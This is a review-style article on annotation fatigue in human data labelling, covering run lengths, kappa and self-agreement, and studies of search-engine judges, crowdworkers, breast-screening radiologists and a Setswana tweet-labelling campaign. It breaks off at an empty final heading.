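# Annotation fatigue: what runs of identical labels and falling agreement reveal about human-labelled data

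## How human labels are produced and checked

Annotation fatigue is the loss of care that can set in when a person labels data for a long time. Labelling, or annotation, means attaching a category, a score or a preference to an item such as a sentence, a photograph or a chatbot's answer. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use these labels to train and test their systems. Labelling is repetitive, and a person who starts the day by judging every item may finish it by repeating one label out of habit. The finished dataset does not mark which labels were given out of habit.

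Labelling without deliberation may leave traces in the labelling log. Two are easy to compute: long runs of identical labels from one person, and falling agreement between people who label the same items. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) reported both in a campaign to label tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. They call labelling without deliberation "autopilot". Both traces can also have innocent causes, so interpreting them requires some knowledge of how labelling ordinarily works.

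### From the screen to the dataset

In principle, anyone can be a labeller. In *Improving Annotation Quality*, Beck (2025) lists researchers, domain experts, company employees, student assistants and crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks on online platforms. He compares labelling to answering a web survey, since both involve looking at something and choosing from a fixed set of answers.

A team that wants to sort tweets into positive, negative and neutral first writes down those labels, then writes guidelines for choosing among them when a tweet is unclear, such as "The bus came at nine again." In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) compiled recommended practices and compared them with 591 papers that introduced datasets. They advise testing the guidelines in a pilot on a small set of difficult items, because changing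 the rules later can force people to redo old labels. Labellers then train by working through practice items and discussing the ones they disagree on.

The main labelling then proceeds in batches, which are fixed sets of items that the team releases together. A session is one stretch of work without a long break, and a batch may take several sessions. After each batch the team checks the quality and decides whether to go on, retrain people or send work back. One check uses gold items, which have a known answer, often from an expert, and are mixed unmarked among the others. Only 9% of the papers with human labelling in Klie and colleagues' collection mention such items. Klie and colleagues also note that teams can enlarge the batches and check less strictly once the process has settled. That makes sense if the main danger is a bad set of rules, but not if it is fatigue, since tired annotators'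 labels would accumulate late in the work.

The bus tweet appears on a labeller's screen. She chooses "neutral", and the platform logs the tweet's number, her code, the label and the time. It may be her 20th tweet of the morning and a colleague's 400th of the evening. Two of the three labellers choose "neutral" and the third chooses "negative". Under a majority vote, the method named most often by papers in Klie and colleagues' collection, the dataset records "neutral". It omits the third labeller's choice unless the team also publishes the individual labels.

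Split votes can be common. In a 2023 project by Haber and colleagues, three people judged whether each of 15,000 comments contained an online attack, and all three agreed on 49.4% of them. For the rest, a single careless vote could have decided the label. These results come from passages reprinted in *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a survey of labelling practice in natural language processing (NLP).

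### What the labels are for

A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones, and it can learn the labellers' mistakes too. In a preference comparison, a labeller sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers train a reward model on many such choices, which then scores a chatbot's answers during training. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, often use human labels as the answer key.

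People also rate the output of AI systems directly. Such rating made up about half of the purposes that Kunilovskaya and colleagues recorded for labelling tasks in papers from 2022 to 2025, while building a dataset or similar resource made up 37.5%. Language models now do some of the rating, but Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* that human judgements then become the standard for evaluating the models' ratings.

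Well-known datasets contain wrong labels. Klie and colleagues cite estimates that 5.8% of labels are wrong in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 23.9% in TACRED, which records relations between people, organisations and other entities in text. These figures include errors from every cause, so they can't be used to work out how many came from tired annotators.

The signs of habitual labelling depend on the form of the task. If the platform randomly chooses which of two answers appears on the left, a labeller who answers out of habit may pick "left" many times in a row while their votes for the two systems look well mixed. This run can be detected only if the log records each answer's position on the screen.

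### Runs of identical labels

A run is an unbroken series of identical labels from one labeller, in the order of submission. Take ten labels, with N for neutral and P for positive:

N N N P P N N N N P

This sequence has four runs, of 3, 2, 4 and 1 labels. The mean run length is the number of labels divided by the number of runs, here 10 / 4 = 2.5. Now put the same ten labels in another order:

N P N N P N N P N N

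That makes seven runs, with a mean length of 10 / 7, or about 1.4. The label mix (the share of each label) is 70% neutral in both sequences. Only the order differs, so the calculation needs the order of submission. Runs in a dataset sorted by tweet number reflect the sorting.

Abdulmumin and colleagues also count runs of five or more identical labels, as a more conservative sign of labelling without deliberation. But even an attentive labeller will produce long runs if they correctly label 95% of tweets neutral.

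### Agreement, kappa and self-agreement

Agreement is the share of items to which two labellers give the same label. Some matches come about by chance, and kappa corrects for them:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Versions of kappa differ in how they calculate chance agreement. Randolph's kappa treats all labels as equally likely, so with three labels chance agreement is 1/3. Cohen's kappa uses how often each labeller chose each label, multiplying the two labellers' shares for each label and adding the products.

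Suppose two people, A and B, mark 100 comments as offensive or acceptable.

| | B: offensive | B: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| A: offensive | 5 | 5 |
| A: acceptable | 5 | 85 |

Suppose two annotators label 100 comments as offensive or acceptable and agree on 90, so observed agreement is 0.90. Randolph's kappa sets chance agreement at 0.50 for two labels, which gives (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement from how often each annotator uses each label. If both call 10% of the comments offensive and 90% acceptable, chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

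Randolph's own scale rates 0.80 as "excellent", while a widely cited scale for Cohen's kappa rates 0.44 as "moderate", though both values come from the same labels. Klie and colleagues warn that such cut-offs are arbitrary. A kappa also means little unless its version is reported. With three labellers, Randolph's version averages agreement over pairs of labellers. The bus tweet, which split them two to one, has one matching pair out of three, so it counts as 1/3 towards the observed agreement.

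High agreement shows that different people can reproduce the labels. It does not show that the labels are right.

Self-agreement is how often a labeller gives the same label when shown the same item again. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, had 16 crowdworkers label 200 texts across four tasks and then label them again two weeks later. The labels matched 74.2% of the time. The texts were chosen because earlier labellers had disagreed about them, so easier texts would probably give a higher figure. Still, some change over time is ordinary inconsistency, and anyone looking for fatigue has to allow for it.

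### Four causes that look alike

Klie and colleagues note that labels can drift because annotators get tired, careless or distracted, gain practice, or receive revised guidelines. Several of these causes produce similar patterns in an annotation log.

A fatigued labeller judges the items at first, then judges them less closely or keeps labelling but stops judging them. Other labellers make little effort from the start, which survey researchers know as speeding and straightlining (choosing the same answer whatever the question). Beck considers both underexplored in research on labelling.

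A labeller can also stay attentive but slowly come to read the rules differently. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) studied one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "exchange" or "disruption". The expert did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa between the rounds was 0.47 to 0.73 for where the segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their labels. Unfamiliarity cannot explain the gap, because the expert had written the scheme, and carelessness is a poor explanation given how often the boundaries matched. The study covers only one person and an unusual task, but it shows how far labels can move under fixed rules.

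Labellers get faster with practice, and this harmless gain in speed can be mistaken for carelessness. In the Setswana campaign, labellers sped up most early on, while agreement held steady. Early labels can even be less reliable than later ones, because labellers have had less practice.

The table sets out what one would expect from each cause on its own. A real log may contain several at once.

| Cause | Onset | Gold items | Repeats of earlier items |
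|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | After a stretch of careful work | Accuracy falls | Late labels depart from early ones |
| Low effort | At the first item | Poor accuracy throughout | Labels change haphazardly, or never change if the labeller always picks the same one |
| Changed reading of the rules | Gradual, or between sessions | Errors gather where two labels meet | Most changes go in one direction |
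| Fluency | Early, then levels off | Accuracy holds or rises | Labels hold, or correct early mistakes |

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, had two people label examples of the device, partly by whether they found them annoying. Among papers from 2026, one labeller's rate of "annoying" rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second. The labeller did the two batches on different days, and the rate was flat within each batch. Fatigue should have produced a trend within a batch, so a new standard on the second day explains the rise better.

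### Disagreement that is not error

The third labeller may have been right about the bus, because "again" can express a complaint, and a reader who waits at that stop every morning will notice it. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for differences between labels that arise because a case is difficult, subjective or has more than one plausible answer. She argues that datasets should keep these differences.

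Such variation occurs even on items that look settled. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) concerns a task in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers had meant to use 12 items for quality control because earlier labellers had been unanimous about them, but the new labellers varied systematically on items of this kind too. They could choose several labels, yet 83% of responses contained just one, so most individuals were not wavering. If the "known answer" to a gold item is disputable, a careful dissenter will be marked as careless.

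Self-agreement might help to distinguish the reasons why annotators disagree. Abercrombie and colleagues propose that people who differ from one another but repeat their own labels probably hold different views. If they also contradict themselves, then under this scheme the item is ambiguous or difficult, or the work is poor. The scheme is sensible, but their own test did not support it. Two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, and these categories did not explain the agreement figures. The two also agreed poorly with each other, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task.

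### What papers report about the process

Published datasets usually lack the information needed to look for fatigue. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers described how labellers were recruited for 90.4% of tasks, mentioned training for 18.7% and made usable guidelines available for 34.1%. None of the survey's 26 categories covers the order of the items, the time of each label or self-agreement, so the survey doesn't measure how often papers report them. Their absence from such a detailed list suggests that researchers in the field don't much expect papers to report them.

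Abercrombie and colleagues found 56 publications that reported self-agreement in an archive of more than 80,000. That is very few, even allowing for the many papers in the archive that had no use for the measure. Of the 56, 15 did not make clear how long the labellers had waited before labelling the same items again. *Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines Is More Cost-Effective Than Late-Stage Validation* (2026) found that only 2 of 47 papers reported when in the process quality checks took place, which is a much less detailed record than the time of each label.

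Computing runs of identical labels requires the order in which items were labelled, and finding where one session ended and the next began requires the times. The antithesis study is a rare example of a paper that reports on labelling order. Its two labellers saw the items in random order, with 80 hidden repeats each. One gave the same label again on 61 of the repeats, and the other on 67. The paper also reports how the rate of "annoying" labels changed over the course of each person's labelling. Because the order was random, a steady trend in that rate would be hard to attribute to differences between the items.

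## How attention fades during a labelling session

If items come in random order, a labeller's 300th label should on average look like her third. Several research groups have searched large labelling logs for a drift between early and late labels. Some found a drift, usually small, and others found almost none. The common explanation for such a drift is that labellers go from making an effort to labelling out of habit in a few steps.

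### From effort to habit

A labeller who rates web pages for a search engine should check whether each page answers the query, whether the source has expertise in the subject, how recent the page is and whether it suits the searcher's country. Each check takes effort, and usually nobody will notice if she skips one. After an hour she may stop at the first rating that seems good enough. Survey researchers call this satisficing, and Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* that people do it more as a questionnaire gets longer.

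The first checks a tired labeller skips are likely to be the ones that seldom change her rating. If nearly every page comes from a decent source, skipping the source check rarely causes a mistake, so she gets no warning to resume it. Eventually she may start each page with an answer in mind and change it only when something looks wrong. That answer could be the most common label, the one whose button is easiest to reach, or the one she gave last.

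These habits would affect a log differently. Skipped checks shorten the time per label. A fixed default lengthens runs of one label and raises its share of the total, while repeating the last label lengthens runs of every label and may leave their shares unchanged. The sequence is still a hypothesis, because a log records only labels and times, and researchers have to infer from them which checks a labeller skipped.

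### Why care might run out

One explanation is that attention draws on a limited capacity, which work uses up and rest restores. Psychologists have used this explanation for the vigilance decrement, the tendency to detect less the longer one keeps watch. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, trace the idea to the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. In the experiments that followed, Royal Air Force observers spent two hours watching a clock hand for an occasional double jump, and their performance dropped after half an hour.

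A rival explanation is that labellers get bored, because monotonous work takes too little thought to hold their attention. A third is that they could carry on carefully but no longer find it worth the effort. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, cite research in which motivation affected how fatigue developed more than hours worked did.

The explanations lead to different expectations about breaks and pay:

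| Explanation | What a break should do | What pay should do |
|---|---|---|
| Depleted capacity | Restore care, more fully after a longer rest | Help little, or only for a while |
| Boredom | Help, though a change of task should help as much | Help little while the work stays dull |
| Changed trade-off | Help little if the reward stays the same | Restore care without any rest, if pay depends on accuracy |

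The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. Breaks reduced the vigilance decrement in several laboratory experiments, but not all. That fits depletion, but breaks could also help by relieving boredom. Beck reviews studies in which higher pay increased the amount of work done but didn't reliably improve its quality. This is a weak test of the trade-off explanation, because annotators on a flat rate earn as much for a careless label as for a careful one. Bonuses for accuracy are a better test, and their results are mixed.

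Beck also describes an experiment in which some workers were told that their labels would help medical research. They did more and better work than those who weren't told this, a difference that is hard to explain by depletion alone. But Hata and colleagues note that workers in research on such framing did each task only a few times, so nobody knows whether the sense of purpose would last through a long campaign.

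### Search ratings at Microsoft Bing

Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, looked for fatigue in several hundred thousand labels that Microsoft had collected while evaluating its search engine, Bing. Judges rated how well a web page served a query, on a five-point scale from "bad" to "perfect". The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100, so one step equals 25 points. The judges had completed training and passed a test, and their work was regularly audited. They were paid by the hour, so they had little reason to rush.

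A session ended when a judge took a break of more than an hour. Within a session, pages and queries came in random order, yet scores rose by 1.09 points per hour, equivalent to one label in 23 moving up a step. The gap between consecutive labels also shrank by 0.016 points per label.

Judges also sped up, by 0.16 seconds with each label. A separate estimate put the rise in scores at 0.013 points per label, which, combined with the hourly figure, suggests a pace of roughly 84 labels an hour. At that pace, a judge would take about 13 seconds less per label after an hour. The trend can't stay linear for long, because the time per label would reach zero after a few hundred labels.

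Practice could explain why judges speed up, but it doesn't obviously explain why they give randomly ordered pages higher and more similar scores as the hours pass. Thomas and colleagues therefore favour fatigue, because a tired judge may find it easier to assume that a page is adequate than to check. They also allow that their interface may have made the buttons for good scores easier to click. Their session analysis covers scores and times but not accuracy, so it can't show whether the later labels were worse.

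Another of their results doesn't fit the fatigue account well. Scores rose the longer people worked during the day, most steeply at 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., but fell the longer they worked overnight. If tired judges drifted towards "good", scores should have risen overnight too. Perhaps tired people default to different scores at different hours, or perhaps some other influence, such as mood, outweighs fatigue at night.

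The time of day affected scores more than the length of the session did. Average scores at different hours ranged from 3.79 points below the overall mean to 2.71 above it, with the lowest between 2 and 6 a.m. and higher ones in the morning and early afternoon. The model allowed for each judge's general level, so these differences were not only due to different people working at different times. The day of the week moved scores by about a point in either direction, in a pattern that varied by country. For example, judges in the United States gave higher scores at weekends, and judges in Spain gave lower scores on Mondays.

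These shifts are large enough to spoil a comparison between two versions of a search engine, which usually differ by a few points at most. A team that had one version labelled before dawn and the other at lunchtime could choose the worse one. Something similar nearly happened in April 2021, when a quality score for one part of Bing's search, which normally varied by about 0.1 points from day to day, dropped by about 1.5 points almost overnight. Thomas and colleagues traced the drop to a few days of labels, especially from judges in a small number of countries, and found that a major religious festival had just begun. They suspect that some judges were tired or hungry, but could not confirm it. When they collected new labels, the score returned to normal.

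The first label of a session also influenced the ones after it. If a judge began with "bad", the share of "bad" among the later labels was 9% higher than usual, and the share of "perfect" was 14% lower. If the first was "perfect", later ones were 47% more likely to be "perfect". This effect, known as anchoring, appeared for all five labels except the rarely used "fair". It was strongest on the second label and disappeared soon after the tenth. Anchoring therefore makes labels alike at the start of a session, when fatigue should be lowest. It is a form of serial dependence, which researchers have also found in other datasets.

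Judges who worked on more kinds of task in a day gave slightly fewer correct answers on gold items, by about 0.3% for each additional kind. This hints that monotony is not the main problem, because if it were, switching between kinds of task should help. But the direction of cause is unclear, since the platform blocks people from tasks they do badly, and they may then move on to others.

All of these effects are small compared with the differences between judges. After adjusting for session length, the model's estimates of individual judges' baselines ranged from 7 to 79 points, and the middle half of judges spanned 13 points. At 1.09 points per hour, a judge would take 12 hours to drift 13 points. A change in who is online can easily look like fatigue in the pooled data, so a search for fatigue has to compare each labeller with their own earlier work.

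### Disagreement after hours of continuous work

In *Minority Reports*, a study on cutting redundant labels, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) used a measure closer to error. They counted how often a worker's answer on a professional labelling platform differed from the majority. In their first dataset, 94 people answered yes-or-no questions about objects in street scenes, such as whether an object was a human being. They gave about 1.04 million answers and spent an average of 0.9 seconds on each. Between 5 and 12 people answered each question, and 4.2% of answers differed from the majority. That figure includes "can't solve" answers.

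The researchers modelled the odds of disagreement against the time *t*, in hours, that a worker had been active without a gap of more than 10 minutes. Their full model also allowed for the type of question, the day, the ambiguity of the image and the skill of the worker. Its estimates for continuous activity amount to

change in log-odds = −0.61*t* + 0.19*t*²

Disagreement follows a U-shaped curve, falling to its lowest point after about 1.6 hours and returning to its starting level after about 3.2 hours. The initial fall looks like warming up, and only the later rise could be fatigue.

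The evidence for that rise is weaker than the million answers suggest. After the first 36 hours of the campaign, the median stretch of continuous work lasted 41 minutes, so most stretches ended while the fitted curve was still falling. A quadratic curve can also turn upwards when the real pattern is an early fall that levels off. However, Liao and colleagues still found the U shape in a simpler model when they redefined a break as a gap of 1, 30 or 60 minutes.

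The effect did not clearly reappear in their second dataset, where 18 people gave about 176,000 answers over two days. Continuous activity had no significant effect after controlling for the worker and the image. This dataset was a less sensitive test because it had so few workers and 94% of the answers were "yes", but it is the only replication they report.

Even in the first dataset, time on task was a weak predictor of which answers would be in the minority, far weaker than the worker's identity or the image. The researchers measured prediction by the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a model that ranks every disagreement above every agreement. Adding continuous activity to the basic model raised it by 0.009. Then adding the worker's identity raised it by a further 0.072, while adding the image instead of the worker's identity raised it by 0.138.

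### Later tweets, fewer "hateful" labels

Beck and colleagues found that labels drifted within batches of only 50 tweets, so drift may not require three hours of continuous work. They had 908 people label 3,000 tweets as hateful, offensive, both or neither, using five versions of the screen layout. The 50th tweet in a batch was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled "hateful" and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled "offensive".

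The researchers considered several causes of the decline. Labellers might put in less effort as they go, or learn the task and become more accurate. Context could also matter, since a mildly rude tweet may seem harmless after a vicious one. The decline was significant in five of the ten combinations of label and screen layout, but those five did not fit the pattern the researchers expected from context, or any other clear pattern. They tentatively suggest fatigue or boredom as the cause, because every layout involved the same number of tweets and labels.

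Their design leaves open the possibility that the tweets at the end of each batch happened to be a little milder. The order within each batch was random, but everyone who labelled a batch saw it in the same order. With 60 batches, each position had only 60 tweets, so chance differences between early and late tweets may not have averaged out. Beck and colleagues mention a failure of randomisation as a possible cause. Giving each labeller a different random order would remove this problem. The reported standard errors also match those obtained by treating all 44,550 labels as independent. Up to 15 of those labels belong to the same tweet and probably resemble one another, so the true uncertainty is likely to be larger.

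Still, both groups seem to have drifted towards the answer that didn't require them to find anything. Bing's judges moved towards "this page is fine", and the tweet labellers towards "nothing wrong here".

### Crowd workers with steady accuracy

Accuracy seems much steadier over weeks and months than within a single session. Hata and colleagues studied three image-labelling tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, in which workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked other people's questions and answers. The researchers followed everyone who completed at least 100 tasks of one kind, and compared each person's accuracy at the start and end of their time on the job.

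| Task | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end |
|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Workers who checked answers also became about 25% faster, going from 4.5 seconds per item to under 3.4. Their measured accuracy did not fall, which is consistent with improvement through practice.

But the study does not rule out fatigue within a session. Hata and colleagues measured progress as a percentage of each person's total tasks, which were often spread over weeks, so a worker who tired every evening and recovered every morning would appear steady.

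The checking task also had a lenient measure of accuracy, which was agreement with the majority of three workers. About 88% of the questions and answers passed that vote, so someone who approved every item without looking would have scored about 88%, the same as the average worker. The writing tasks had a related weakness, because sentences general enough to fit almost any image still counted as correct. The researchers estimated that about 7% of the people describing images and 2% of those writing questions came to write such sentences.

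Hata and colleagues then tested whether workers do only as much as they need to get paid. They randomly assigned 1,134 people to a standard of 96% or 70% correct on recent gold items, and showed only some of them the standard and their own rating. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, with no significant difference between them. This result counts against the simplest version of the trade-off explanation, although workers on the platform also have an approval record to protect, which gives them a reason to exceed the minimum.

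The standard did change who stayed. Of the 267 people who faced the strict standard and could see their rating, 200 stopped once they fell below it. If workers leave when the job goes badly, the remaining group will look steady, and the same may be true if they leave because they are tired.

### Reading order in breast screening

Screening mammograms is a lot like labelling. An expert looks at one set of X-ray images after another and decides each time whether to recall the woman for further tests. Only a few of the women have cancer. In England two experts examine each woman's images, normally in the same order, so if both tire during a batch, the same women are examined by both experts when they are tired.

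*Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* is the protocol for a randomised trial of a simple remedy for fatigue. Two experts read each batch of mammograms, and in one of the trial's two arms the second expert read the batch in reverse order, so that the two would be at their best for different women. If fatigue were causing missed cancers, this should have raised the number found. The trial covered more than a million women, and the change of order had no effect.

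The batches were short, with a median of 35 women, so fatigue may not have had time to build up. But many experts read several batches without a break, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used the time stamps to join these into longer sessions, covering 360 experts and up to 200 women in a row. The experts found the same proportion of cancers late in a session as early on. The study counted cancers that came to light through symptoms within three years among those missed, which is a much firmer standard than other labellers' votes.

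But the experts called back fewer women as a session went on, from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% by the 200th woman, and their average time per woman fell from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds. The same declines appeared when experts read a batch in reverse, so the order of the women did not cause them. Detection held steady, so the later decisions had fewer false alarms and were more accurate overall.

Signal detection theory offers a way to describe this. It separates the ability to tell two kinds of case apart from the willingness to choose one of the answers:

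ability: *d′* = *z*(sensitivity) − *z*(1 − specificity)

threshold: *c* = −½ [*z*(sensitivity) + *z*(1 − specificity)]

Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, specificity is the share of healthy women cleared, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that the experts' ability stayed about the same while their threshold rose, meaning they needed stronger signs before recalling a woman.

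About half of the fall in recalls came within the first 40 women, which seems early for exhaustion. In *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012) had already seen a change at one centre between the first ten cases after a break and the next ten. A break also partly reset the threshold, and a longer break reset it further. If the experts were depleted, a break should help them recover, but the rested experts gave more false alarms and found no more cancers.

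Whether this counts as a vigilance decrement depends on the definition. In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) used the term for a fall in sensitivity or a rise in specificity. The English experts' specificity rose without a fall in sensitivity, but the 2024 analysis reports no decrement.

A higher threshold can also mean that radiologists find fewer cancers. In a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists, false alarms fell by 10 per 1,000 women over the first 100 cases of a session, and cancers found fell by 0.2 per 1,000, or about 5%. The study could not count missed cancers, and the radiologists may have put difficult cases aside for later. If the result is right, radiologists in Norway missed some cancers because of much the same rise in threshold that prevented needless tests in England.

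### When fatigue shows up

How well people sustain attention seems to depend a great deal on whether they control the pace. Most labelling is closer to reading a mammogram, which stays on the screen until the expert decides, than to watching a radar display, where a signal vanishes whether or not the operator is ready. In a study of 22 airport baggage screeners, those who could work for up to an hour and stop when they liked detected simulated threats as well as those who kept to the usual 20 minutes. Performance did decline with time when the workload was high. Hourly quotas could recreate that pressure in labelling, even though each item stays on the screen.

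How attention fades may also depend on how demanding each item is. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, tried checking the claims in long research reports written by AI, where a single difficult claim can take hours. In a pilot they saw "pronounced attention decay over long annotation sessions": annotators focused well on the first several claims and did worse later. This is an observation from people who did the work, and they give no figures for the decline. Still, it suggests that results from one-second image questions may understate the problem for demanding tasks.

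The effect of fatigue on accuracy depends on how often the labeller's default label is right. If nearly every item is acceptable, a labeller who drifts towards "acceptable" will make few extra mistakes, and overall accuracy will barely change. But those mistakes will fall on the rare offensive comments or faulty answers, which are often what the project set out to find. Gold items can reveal this only if they include enough of these rare cases, both early and late in the session.

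## A sentiment-labelling campaign in which both signals appeared

Unusually, the Setswana campaign kept a log detailed enough to check the same labellers for both long runs of identical labels and falling agreement. Over ten weeks, Abdulmumin and colleagues saw three labellers agree less and less while their runs grew longer. The researchers blame fading engagement and a schedule that left labellers working days apart, but the cause of the decline in agreement is much less clear than the decline itself.

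### Three students and seven batches

The labellers were undergraduate students of African languages and native speakers of Setswana, and they earned the university's standard hourly rate. They practised on 65 tweets in two rounds, discussing their disagreements in between, and then worked through seven batches of 500. They labelled each of the 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate.

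The hard choice was usually between negative and neutral. Under the guidelines, a factual statement about a bad event was neutral, and only an explicit judgement made a tweet negative. But people who comment on politics in Setswana are often indirect or ironic, so they may word a complaint as a plain fact.

The students worked in LightTag, a commercial labelling tool. Its founder explains that the tool stores every act of labelling as a separate event and normally shows one item at a time (Perry, 2021, *LightTag*). In this campaign it recorded the exact time of each label and hid the students' choices from one another.

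### Agreement fell and runs grew longer

Randolph's kappa fell from 0.92 in batch 1 to 0.60 in batch 7. With five labels, chance agreement is 1/5, so two labellers disagreed on about 6% of tweets in the first batch and 32% in the last. The largest drop was from 0.82 in batch 4 to 0.64 in batch 5. Kappa for the whole campaign was 0.76, which counts as "excellent" on Randolph's scale but doesn't show the decline.

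Agreement has declined in at least one similar project. For *NaijaSenti* (2022), Muhammad, Adelani and colleagues had three native speakers per language label tweets in four Nigerian languages, using the same tool and the same five labels. They expected agreement to improve with experience, but overall it fell over 30 batches of 1,000 tweets, even though the labellers met after each batch to discuss tweets that all three had labelled differently, and the team kept revising the guidelines. The researchers did not investigate the cause.

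In the Setswana campaign, mean run length rose from 1.4–1.5 labels in the practice round to 1.7–1.9 in batches 6 and 7. In a batch of 500, that means about 280 runs instead of 345. The rise was consistent for labellers B and C but weaker and more erratic for A. Runs of five or more also became more common, mainly for B and C from batch 5 onwards. Agreement was lowest in those same batches, so Abdulmumin and colleagues suspect that both changes occurred because B and C had begun to label automatically.

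The paper calls the increase in runs statistically significant but reports no test. The practice round is also an unreliable baseline, because each labeller produced only about 45 runs in it. Five fewer runs would have raised the mean run length from 1.44 to 1.63. Even attentive labellers can be expected to produce some long runs, since about 85% of the tweets in the final dataset are negative or neutral.

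### Where the labellers disagreed

Pairs of labellers split between negative and neutral 1,448 times and between positive and neutral 420 times. The overall kappa implies about 2,080 disagreements, so roughly 70% were between negative and neutral.

Abdulmumin and colleagues give two accounts of how this confusion developed. In their results, they say it intensified in the later batches, which they take as a sign of less careful work. In their discussion, they say it was stable and attribute the fall in kappa to growing confusion between all pairs of labels. This confusion could have grown while remaining the largest source of disagreement throughout. But confusion can't have grown much across all pairs if, as they also report, mix-ups involving "mixed" and "indeterminate" stayed negligible.

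Their charts don't settle the question, because they compare raw counts from 1,565 early tweets with counts from 2,000 late ones. Even a constant rate of disagreement would give 28% more cases in the late group. That is far too little to explain the fall in kappa, but it makes the charts hard to interpret. The disagreement rate for each pair of labels in each batch would be more useful. If nearly all the extra disagreement was between negative and neutral, the students may have been attentive but interpreting the rule in increasingly different ways. Carelessness should also have produced more mistakes on plainly positive tweets.

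### Speed, length and language

The labellers' median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds during practice to under 9 seconds by batch 6. They sped up most between batches 1 and 2, well before the steep fall in kappa. They also spent nearly the same time on a tweet whether all three agreed, split two to one or all disagreed. Abdulmumin and colleagues conclude that speed does not predict agreement.

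Some of the gain in speed probably came from practice. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) treats roughly the first 25 tweets as an early phase in which people get faster. The Setswana labellers kept speeding up for much longer, so they may also have been giving each tweet less thought. The tweet-level result doesn't rule this out, because easy tweets get quick labels that match, careless labels are quick but often don't match, and the two effects could cancel out. Comparing each label's time with that labeller's usual time for a tweet of the same length would be more informative.

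Agreement fell only slightly as tweets got longer, from a kappa of 0.77 for tweets of 4–6 tokens (words or parts of words) to 0.76, 0.74 and finally 0.73 for those of 16 or more. The researchers see no consistent trend, although the values fall at every step. Kappa was 0.757 both for the 2,497 tweets where language-identification software ranked Setswana as the most likely language and for the 1,058 where it ranked Setswana second, usually behind the closely related Northern Sotho.

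The researchers infer from these results that the labellers changed and the tweets did not get harder. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a short tweet in unmistakable Setswana can still be hard to label if it is ironic. The researchers also don't report shuffling the tweets before dividing them into batches. If the later batches contained more political commentary, agreement could have fallen and runs could have lengthened while the labellers stayed just as careful.

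### Labels given within a minute of each other

For each tweet, Abdulmumin and colleagues measured the time between the first and last of its three labels. The final column below is calculated from their kappa values.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa | Pairs of labels that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 | 2% |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 | 16% |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 | 16% |
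| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 | 28% |

The researchers call timing the dominant predictor of agreement. They suggest that people who label a tweet at about the same time have similar energy and read borderline cases similarly, and that no session in between has shifted their standards.

However, the gaps grew as the campaign went on, from an average of less than a day in batches 1 and 2 to more than 20 days in batch 7. Batches 4 to 7 contain 2,000 tweets, with an average kappa of about 0.67. The group labelled more than a day apart contains 2,148 tweets, with a kappa of 0.65. These are probably mostly the same tweets, so the table can't show whether agreement was lower because of the long gaps or because of something else that changed over the ten weeks, such as growing fatigue.

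The dates give some reason to doubt that long gaps between labels caused most of the fall in agreement. Batch 5 ran from 10 to 18 April, so no tweet in it could have waited much more than a week for its last label. The average gap in batch 7 was more than twice as long, yet kappa was only 4 points lower. But gaps may reduce agreement in the first day or two and have little further effect after that.

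But lateness alone can't explain a kappa of 0.98. Batch 1 had the highest agreement of the seven batches, at 0.92. The 901 tweets labelled within a minute would not fit into one batch, so they must have had better agreement than other tweets from the same part of the campaign. Something about labelling at the same moment seems to have raised agreement.

### Were the students working side by side?

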